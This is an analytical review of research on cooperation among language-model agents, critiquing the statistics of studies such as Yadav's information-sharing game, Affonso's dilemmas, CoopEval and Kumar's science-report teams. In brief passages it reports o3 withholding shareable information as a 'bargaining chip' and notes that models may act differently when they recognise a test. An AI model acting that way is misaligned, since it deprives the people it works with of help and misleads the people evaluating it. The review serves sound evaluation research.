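Krakauer followed the general factor over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, although even five unrelated benchmarks would give at least 20%. Part of the 90% comes from progress over time, since later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%.

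Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the factor was strongest while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger, which raised all the scores together. It weakened when some developers trained models to reason at length before answering. That training helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts, so a single ranking described the models less well.

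The account is plausible, but the 64% barely supports it. If only four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance, because so few scores can easily correlate by chance. Krakauer accepts that this group is too small to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also have weakened the correlations, because once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly noise.

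After the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general factor, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. If those scores also have similar variances, their average correlation must be about −1/4, regardless of the models' abilities. The two clearly positive correlations are better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated 0.53 with programming.

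If capability is splitting in this way, researchers who want to remove its effect from cooperation scores should use more than one capability index. A model's rank may depend on whether the index gives more weight to long reasoning or broad knowledge.

### Output in a game where helping is free

Yadav and colleagues compared cooperation with capability directly. In their game, ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other copies hold. A public directory lists which copy holds each piece, and a copy that sends a piece also keeps it. A simple program that requests everything it lacks, answers every request and submits finished work immediately completes about 204 tasks, which the researchers treated as the best possible result.

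OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of that total, while the more capable o3 reached 17%. Across eight models, output had a correlation of only 0.16 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

Eight models are too few for that conclusion. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3):

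arctanh(0.16) ± 1.96/√5 = 0.161 ± 0.877

Converting the two ends back to correlations gives a 95% interval from about −0.61 to 0.78. So more capable models might cooperate considerably worse, or their capability might largely determine how well they do in the game. The upper end is above 0.76, so the game could be as closely tied to general capability as some of the standard benchmarks Haznitrama and colleagues analysed. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation assumes unrelated models and four of the eight came from OpenAI. A researcher would need about 29 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

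The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more reliable because each result is an average of five runs and the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. A more capable model can therefore do worse, but one pair of models isn't enough to rule out an overall trend.

Random variation in the game scores is unlikely to explain the lack of a strong relationship with capability. Yadav and colleagues repeated the game with 20 copies of each model instead of ten, and the two rankings of the eight models correlated at about 0.93. The capability ratings may be a bigger problem, because they measure which answers people like in conversation, and that is only loosely related to how well a model tracks requests among ten agents.

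### Failing to understand and failing to help

Yadav and colleagues tested all eight models with software doing either the answering or the asking. Low output points to a lack of competence when software answers the requests, and to a failure to help when software makes them. The table gives output as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Model | Ordinary game | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
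|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 76 | 71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 95 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 26 | 86 |
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 14 | 30 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern to o3, doing well when it only had to respond to others but poorly at asking for what it needed. Across the eight models, the last two columns correlate at about −0.17. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, but there is no sign here that the models that understood the game best were also the most helpful. The correlation of 0.16 with capability is for the ordinary game, which combines understanding and helpfulness.

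The models' private notes help explain the low scores in the last column. Each copy wrote its reasoning every round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining and o3 could send the piece without losing it. When the researchers gave the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus did not make the game easier to understand, so it probably made o3 more willing to share.

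o3-mini's output was low when software made the requests, more likely because it had trouble handling so many of them than because it was unwilling to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues class it with o3 as a model that fails to cooperate, based on that low output. But a keyword search found that only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, even though the runs they came from averaged just 27 tasks. The search could have missed motives that the model did not write down.

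### Willingness across companies and versions

Affonso's comparison of 25 models measures disposition to cooperate more broadly, averaging each model's cooperation rate over ten games. The averages range from 1.5% to 71.5%. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include contributing to a public good and sharing a limited resource. Affonso concludes that these tendencies cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks.

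The published rates support this less clearly than they might seem to. The study's nine frontier models, the companies' larger and more expensive ones, cooperated 55% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the other 16. That difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between cooperation and being a frontier model.

The comparison isn't fair, however, because the two groups had different opponents, and a model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often if its opponents do. The 16 cheaper models played one another as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The frontier models played only the programs, and played each game only once against each program.

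Opponents may not explain the whole gap. In rounds that followed a cooperative move by the other player, the frontier models cooperated 75% of the time on average and the cheaper ones 47%. But four of the nine frontier models came from Anthropic, whose models were unusually cooperative. Excluding all Anthropic models reduces the gap in overall cooperation from 25 percentage points to 14.

Comparisons between versions of the same product are more informative, because each sequence in the following table consists of models tested under the same design:

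| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI frontier | GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Newer versions are usually more capable, yet cooperation fell in three of these lines and rose in two. This suggests that capability alone does not determine how often a model cooperates. The direction of change also varied within companies, with Google's small models becoming more cooperative and its large ones less so.

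Affonso claims that the company that made a model is the main predictor of its cooperation, ahead of its size, reasoning ability and generation. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, company accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation rates, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Nearly two-thirds of the variance is between models from the same company. The table Affonso cites for the claim lists company averages but gives no comparable figures for size or reasoning ability.

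A cooperation rate can also fall because a model plans well. In ten-round games where both models knew when the game would end, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% and 57% of the time in those rounds. Defecting in the last round earns Gemini 3 Pro more and is the right move for a selfish player under game theory, but it lowers the model's cooperation rate. Using that rate to measure skill would therefore penalize the model for a correct calculation.

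Even the disposition to cooperate may not be a single trait. Affonso reports that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less when bargaining than other models did. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time but scored 0.59 on a trust index that ranged from 0.03 to 0.66 across the models.

### Coordination and social reasoning

The same 25 models varied much less in coordination games than in how often they cooperated. Affonso measures the spread of scores by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. The same formula gives about 0.52 for the cooperation rates.

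Some of this contrast comes from the scale. Two players choosing at random between two options match half the time, so coordination rates rarely get close to zero, whereas cooperation rates can. If the coordination scores averaged about 0.74, the middle of their range, subtracting a chance rate of 0.5 would raise the coefficient to about 0.19. The models would still differ much less in coordination than in cooperation.

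Affonso describes this as convergence on rational play. That convergence doesn't show that coordination skill depends on general capability. The most expensive model cost about 30 times as much per trial as the cheapest ones, but Affonso found no detectable difference in strategic competence between price levels. These games are probably too simple to distinguish strong models from weak ones. A harder test might reveal differences in skill that closely match differences in capability.

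In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that can read both text and images on 100 harder games, adapted from popular phone and computer games. The best model scored less than 10% of a typical person's score. Three annotators rated how much each game required each of seven abilities, including planning, memory and social reasoning, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate a separate score for each ability.

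The models' ranking on social reasoning correlated 0.82 with their ranking on MMToM-QA, a test of working out what people believe and want. General capability could explain this apparent convergent validity, since the overall ranking on all the games correlated 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. A comparison between the social scores and that index is missing. If the social games and MMToM-QA each correlated 0.9 with general capability, capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. Their partial correlation after controlling for capability would be only about 0.05.

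With seven models, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.18 to 0.97 for the social correlation and 0.64 to 0.99 for the general one. Ying and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the sample of models is small. Social reasoning was the main demand in only one of the 100 games, so the social score comes mostly from games that demand more of other abilities. Social reasoning also differs from cooperation, since knowing what another player wants is just as useful for beating that player as for cooperating with them.

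### Why the results seem to conflict

Separating ability from disposition removes most of the apparent conflict between these results. Ying and colleagues measured what models could do, and their results closely followed general capability. Affonso's cooperation rates mostly reflect what models chose to do, and as models improved, cooperation rose in some cases and fell in others. Yadav and colleagues measured a total that depends on both ability and disposition.

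A simple model shows how such a total can hide a strong link with capability. Suppose that a group's output is skill multiplied by willingness to help:

log(output) = log(skill) + log(willingness)

Suppose also that skill is perfectly correlated with capability, that willingness is unrelated to capability, and that willingness has four times the variance of skill on this scale. The correlation between output and capability is then only √(1/(1 + 4)), or about 0.45. In a sample of eight models, chance could easily reduce the observed correlation to 0.16.

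This explanation does not fit all the results. In Yadav and colleagues' competence test, the small models o3-mini and GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so skill at this game did not simply follow general capability. Capability and disposition may not be independent either. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its two small ones about 40%, but the models faced different opponents, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

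The findings also come from models that have since been replaced by stronger ones. Yadav and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the main comparison by Ying and colleagues included models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest models in Affonso's study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since a single update could change a cooperation rate by 20 percentage points or more, the published rates don't reliably show how current models behave. The method of automating one side of an exchange should stay useful for longer, because researchers can apply it to any new model.

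To test whether models have a general cooperative ability, researchers would have to apply that method in several common-interest games. They would need each model's skill score in each game, with willingness held constant, and its scores on a broad set of non-social tests. If the skill scores still correlated across games after researchers controlled for general capability, that would be evidence of a separate cooperative ability. Yadav and colleagues have such skill scores for only one game.

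## Experiments that change the wording, the partner or the rules

Most comparisons of language models test each model under one set of conditions. Researchers can learn more about a supposed trait by testing the same models with a different story around the game, different players or different rules. If the scores reflect a stable trait, the models should rank in roughly the same order when an irrelevant detail changes.

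Their average may still move. Suppose that three agents play a prisoner's dilemma presented as a story about rival businesses, then play for the same payoffs in a story about friends. The table gives their cooperation rates, with two possible results for the second story:

| Agent | Business story | Friends story, same order | Friends story, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 50% |
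| B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The average rises from 40% to 70% either way. As with the teams that played word-making and Whac-a-Mole, only a change in the agents' order is direct evidence against a trait. The shift in the average still matters for predicting how often A will cooperate.

Three agents are too few to test whether a ranking holds, since they would keep the same order by chance one time in six. If all the agents defect, they can't be ranked.

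### The same payoffs in a different story

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that irrelevant changes in framing strongly affect how language models behave, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It adds that a model with poor strategic skills may "cooperate" without any strategic intention, so its choice is weak evidence of what a more competent model would do.

Recent studies confirm that wording changes average cooperation rates. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about sharing with friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points over a business story with identical payoffs. This estimate covers three models and four games. It is based on reconstructed published rates rather than new runs, and includes a cautious 30% reduction. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic stories. Across 14 models, the share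 of choices that matched the selfish equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 points, and the share that maximised the players' total payoff fell by 10.6. With no story, models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

Averages like these don't show whether the models' ranking changed. That requires separate results for each model under each wording, which *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports for four models in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper varies the instructions, the description of the player's persona and the format of the model's memory of earlier rounds.

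A model's familiarity with a famous game is harder to remove than the story the game is presented in. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the usual names of the two actions with "blue" and "yellow". Several models still cooperated more than people did, so the word "cooperate" cannot fully explain their higher cooperation. But a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs.

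### Telling agents how alike they are

A player whose partner usually makes the same choices has a possible reason to cooperate. Suppose that two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Both plan to defect, and one considers switching. If the partner would also switch with probability b, the expected payoff from cooperating is

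2b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b

which beats the 1 from defecting when b is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory accepts it, because one player's choice is evidence of the other's. Causal decision theory rejects it, because neither choice causes the other, and recommends defecting however similar the players are.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from never cooperating at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at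 a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

The models' ranking by cooperation therefore changed. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every similarity score, so it was the most cooperative of the nine models when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but less cooperative than six others when the score was 100%.

This reversal is weaker evidence against a trait than it looks, because similarity between the players may be relevant to the choice. In their written reasoning, the models nearly always gave their own payoff as a goal and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare. Most of the models that cooperated seem to have concluded that cooperating served their own interests, so they differed from those that didn't cooperate more in their decision theory than in their willingness to give something up.

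Some of the other changes affected only the wording. Several models cooperated less when the prompt described how much the players differed instead of how similar they were, although the information was the same. Naming a benchmark as the source of the score also changed how the models ranked. Without a named benchmark, neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor GPT 5.4 mini cooperated at a score of 100%. When the prompt named one, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose, with high rates from 60% upwards, while GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as before.

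The source of the score mattered little. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%.

### Four dilemmas under four kinds of rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept four games the same and changed the rules around them. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the recipient decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If both name $5, they earn 5 each, but if one drops to $4, that seller gets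 6 and the other gets 2.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection gains 1 point now but costs 1 point in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. On average, 0.8/0.2 = 4 more rounds follow.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but players see how their new partners have behaved.
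- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them according to a public plan, such as cooperating if both delegate and defecting if only one does.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does.

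The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Each mechanism can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, so the results depend more on strategic skill than those of a single prisoner's dilemma do.

The table gives each model's average payoff over the four games, with all possible match-ups. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

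| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
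| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition recovered more than half of the possible gain when partners stayed the same, but the share recovered fell to 0.32 when partners changed and players had to rely on reputation. Giving players a record that also covered their partners' earlier partners lowered it to 0.23.

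The models ranked in a fairly similar order under repetition, mediation and contracts. The rank correlation is 0.83 between repetition and each of the other two, and 0.54 between mediation and contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score under contracts comes mainly from the public goods game, where its result varied widely between runs. Without that game, its average rises from 0.56 to about 0.85, and the order under contracts matches the order under repetition exactly. General capability could explain much of this agreement, since GPT-4o and the small Qwen model rank near the bottom under all three mechanisms.

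The models' ranking under reputation is nearly the reverse of their ranking under repetition, with a correlation of −0.71. But with only six models, a correlation that large would often appear even if the true correlation were zero. The scores are also payoffs rather than cooperation rates. GPT-4o had the lowest payoff without a mechanism because it cooperated about half the time and others exploited it. The Gemini models may have been exploited in a similar way under reputation. Only they free-rode or undercut their partners less than half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Their low payoffs may therefore reflect greater willingness to cooperate rather than less skill.

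A payoff also depends on who else is playing. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average payoff in repeated games rose from 0.59 to 0.99, although the models themselves did not change.

People have good reason to cooperate less when their partners keep changing, because a stranger cannot return a favour later. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. Several models cooperated at about the same rate in both conditions. A skilled cooperator should respond when reciprocity stops being possible, so this steadiness may not reflect cooperative ability.

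### How much of a Hanabi score belongs to the scaffold

Hanabi is a better test of ability than these dilemmas because all players share the score. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 language models from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in teams of two to five copies of itself, and compared three scaffolds. The simplest, Watson, describes the current state of the game. Sherlock adds strategic advice and the game software's list of what each card could still be. Mycroft removes that help, so each model must track the cards in its own notes from turn to turn.

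The models' ranking depended partly on how much of the record-keeping the scaffold did for them. With Watson, o3 had the highest scores in games with two, three and four players. With Sherlock, xAI's Grok-3-mini overtook it in the three-player and four-player games, scoring 18.0 and 17.4 out of 25. From Sherlock to Mycroft, o3's score fell by only about 1.2 points on average, compared with 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

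With Sherlock's help, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.4 points higher, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not use extended reasoning, scored 4.1 points lower. A single model's score can also vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 points in two-player games on an earlier benchmark but 14.2 here with a simple prompt.

The broad ranking changed less between scaffolds than the ranking of the top models did. With Watson, the leading reasoning models scored above 13 and the other models below 10. Sherlock generally widened that gap, because it helped most reasoning models and hurt nearly all the others. An evaluator could use any of these scaffolds to separate strong Hanabi players from weak ones, but should not name a best player from one scaffold alone. The scores are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced the ones in the study.

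Changing the partners gave some evidence of a cooperative ability that belongs to the model. Replacing one o4-mini with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised a team's average score by about 1.7 points, and mixed teams scored between all-o4-mini and all-Grok-3-mini teams. This is encouraging because agents trained only by self-play often fail completely with unfamiliar partners, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

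### Organising the group

A group's score may also depend on how its designers organise it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a game in which each chooses a whole number and tries to make the group's total match a hidden target. They cannot communicate, do not know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

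Identical players do badly at this. If the target is 53 and all ten choose 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and they may alternate between the two totals forever. To reach 53, three have to move to 6 while seven stay at 5.

Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each copy had a different persona, and 200 in which the copies also had an instruction to think about what the others might do. To detect roles, he measured how far each copy's number was from an equal share of the target, and whether it stayed high or low. Personas produced more consistent differences between the copies, and the extra instruction produced more still. The copies' current choices reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when the copies had that instruction. Riedl takes this predictive link as a sign of coordination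 towards a shared goal.

Yet the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. A statistical analysis suggested that the extra instruction helped indirectly, by making the copies' behaviour more complementary, but the effect was small and uncertain (p = 0.053). Riedl reports higher success with the added prompts for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can create roles among identical models, but much weaker evidence that these roles make a group more successful.

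Rules for sharing information had a clearer effect on results. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) divided 16 clues to a puzzle among several copies of a model. A set of rules, which Han calls an institution, determined which clues each copy saw and allowed a report into a shared table only if it matched the original clue. When three copies saw two clues each, the group found the answer 26% of the time. When four copies saw four clues each, covering all 16, the group found it every time.

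Groups running the small Llama 3.1 8B with these rules beat groups running the much larger Llama 3.3 70B without them by 58 percentage points (95% interval 44 to 72), using the same number of model calls. In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, and voting or debate only reinforced the mistake. Rules that checked each report against the evidence gave the small model a 68-point lead.

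A stronger model can sometimes do without such rules. Han tested three newer models on other tasks, such as replacing outdated records and finding the right expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with working rules than with deliberately broken ones, while DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a good deal from working rules and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in between. But these tests left out the puzzle with scattered clues, in which even a very capable model cannot use a clue it hasn't received.

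## Whether game scores predict teamwork outside the games

Someone choosing AI agents for a team needs a score that predicts how well the team will work (criterion validity), whether or not the score reflects a general cooperative ability. In human groups, the collective intelligence factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the test. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) looks for a similar link in AI agents by testing the same language models in games and in teams that write scientific reports.

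### Six games and a science report

Kumar and colleagues used 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from 12 families. In the standard version of each game, ten copies of one model play in two groups of five:

| Game | What each player does | Score recorded | Best choice if all choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort minus their own | Average effort | 10 |
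| Common pool | Takes 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100; the remainder triples and all players share it | Average extraction | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | Does the same, then may pay 1 token to cost a member of their own group 2 | Average extraction | 0 |
| Collective Risk | Contributes 0 to 10 tokens in each of ten rounds; if the total is below 100, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings | Average contribution per round | 1 |
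| O-Ring | Withdraws 0 to 10 units from a pool of 200 to do work that fails if any team member does nothing | Average withdrawal | 6 |
| Public goods | Keeps ten tokens, or puts them in a group pool that doubles or a pool for everyone that grows by half | Average given to the group pool | 10 |

In the science task, four teams work in sequence on an invented dataset about, for example, animal populations or faulty sensors. The first team prepares the data, the second builds a statistical model, the third evaluates it, and the fourth writes the report. Each team has two or three agents, all running the same language model. The teams pass files to one another, can ask for work to be redone, and pay for their tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10. A language model then rates the report for accuracy, quality and completeness.

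The analysis has two levels. The first allows for chance in the game scores:

observed score(i, g) ~ Normal(θ(i, g), SE(i, g)²)

Here θ(i, g) is model i's true tendency in game g, and SE is the standard error of its average. If a model's withdrawals have a standard deviation of 2 over 50 simulations, the standard error is 2/√50, or about 0.28. The second level predicts the rating of model i's report under condition k:

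rating(i, k) ~ Normal(α + Σ β(g) θ(i, g) + γ x(k) + δ b(i), τ²)

The β values measure how strongly each game predicts the rating. The term x(k) covers conditions such as the budget and the dataset. The term b(i) controls for general capability, using the model's size, whether it reasons at length, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

### What the games predicted

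The table gives the estimated change in each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model's game score is one standard deviation higher:

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Extraction with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective Risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
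| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods contribution | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Only O-Ring withdrawal has the same sign in all three columns. Models that withdrew less wrote more accurate, higher-quality and more complete reports. For the other games, the same behaviour goes with better reports on one measure and worse on another. For example, models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote higher-quality but less accurate and less complete reports. All the estimates except 0.043 have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

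Some of these estimates also changed sign between versions of the study. In an earlier version, which analysed 34 models, higher Weakest-Link effort went with better reports on all three measures. In the later version, which added models, conditions and the mathematics control, higher effort went with lower quality and completeness. The estimate for extraction with sanctions changed from −0.578 to +0.311 for completeness. The O-Ring estimates were negative in both versions, but the two versions share much of their data.

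The estimates for the two common pool games are large and opposite in sign, probably because models behave similarly in both games. When two predictors are closely correlated, a regression can estimate their combined effect much more reliably than their separate effects. Here, a model one standard deviation higher on both scores would have a predicted quality only 0.131 higher (0.651 − 0.520). If the two extraction scores had a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimate would be about ten times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3).

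Kumar and colleagues estimated both levels together, so the report ratings affected their estimates of the supposed tendencies in the games. As a check, they estimated the tendencies from the games alone. The O-Ring results barely changed, at −0.022, −0.129 and −0.214. They conclude that the other results were mostly stable too. However, the quality estimate for extraction with sanctions halved to −0.261, and the share of variance in quality that the model explained fell from 53% to 41%.

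### What O-Ring withdrawal measures

The most consistent predictor is also hard to interpret. In the O-Ring game, a team's production is

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (w₁/10) × (w₂/10) × … × (w₅/10)

where w₁ to w₅ are its members' withdrawals. If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20. Players pay 1 for each unit they withdraw, whether or not the teams succeed. Suppose that all ten players withdraw 5. They leave 150 of the 200 units, so each team produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵, or about 23, and everyone loses 5. Other choices give these results:

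| Everyone withdraws | Each team produces | Each player nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 8 | 197 | 12 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

Average withdrawal therefore does not rise or fall steadily with cooperation. Withdrawing 6 instead of 5 turns a loss into the best possible result, but withdrawing more than 6 is wasteful. A lower average suggests better cooperation in a model that usually withdraws 9 but worse cooperation in one that usually withdraws 6. An average of 5 could also come from a model that withdraws nothing in half its games and 10 in the rest.

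Kumar and colleagues conclude that models that withdraw from joint work perform worse. But players in this game make their contributions from what they withdraw, so a player who opts out of the joint work withdraws nothing. The result makes more sense if most models withdrew more than 6 and the better ones avoided waste. Distance from 6, or the share of games in which both teams succeeded, would be a better measure.

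The game also doesn't test willingness to make a sacrifice, because a selfish player should choose 6 once the others do. If nine players withdraw 6 and the tenth withdraws 5, the tenth player's team produces about 46 and the whole system fails, so the tenth player loses 5 instead of gaining 14. A good result depends on working out the right number and expecting the others to do the same, which is closer to ability than to disposition.

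### One disposition or several

Kumar and colleagues call cooperative disposition a "distinct, measurable property" that cannot be reduced to general ability. The O-Ring estimates support part of this claim, because they hold after controlling for five measures of capability. But they do not show that there is only one such property or that it is cooperation. If one disposition drove play in all six games, more cooperative play in each should generally go with better reports. Yet report quality was higher for models that took more from the common pool, the selfish choice.

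The direct test of a general cooperative ability would be to correlate the six game scores across the models, but Kumar and colleagues do not report this. The raw averages would need rescaling first, for example as distance from the best choice in each game. Otherwise, a habit of choosing large numbers could look like a trait. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose close to the maximum in three games. Their high effort in Weakest-Link looks cooperative, their extraction of 9.5 to 10 from the common pool looks selfish, and their Collective Risk contributions of 8.7 to 9.8 per round were mostly wasted. If they also chose close to the maximum in the O-Ring game, that game's link with poor reports could come from models that pay little attention to the rules.

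The study also tested a prompt to think about what other players might be thinking. In the games, it moved models closer to the best collective outcome by about 4% of the distance between selfish play and that outcome. The same kind of prompt did not improve the reports' accuracy or quality. This counts somewhat against a causal link, but the change in the games was so small that any resulting change in the reports would be hard to detect.

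### How much the prediction can support

Each model's game scores are the same across all its reports, so the link between games and teamwork has to be estimated from only 41 models, despite the thousands of reports. With so few models, the second level has to estimate the effects of 11 predictors, six based on games and five on capability. The published equation also has no term for other lasting differences between models, such as skill at writing reports, so it treats reports by the same model as independent once the predictors are accounted for.

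The later version has 3,473 rated conditions, or about 85 per model. If the unexplained parts of one model's ratings correlate at 0.2, a rough correction multiplies the variance of a game estimate by about 1 + 84 × 0.2 = 17.8 and makes its interval about 4.2 times as wide. The O-Ring interval for accuracy would then run from −0.046 to zero, while those for quality and completeness would still exclude zero. Accounting for related models would widen the intervals further, because the 41 models include pairs that share the same parameters and differ only in whether they reason at length.

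Strong models also make up a small part of the sample. The six models with the highest scores on the knowledge test contributed 99 conditions in total, while one small Granite model contributed 179. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the large commercial models that companies are most likely to use in teams.

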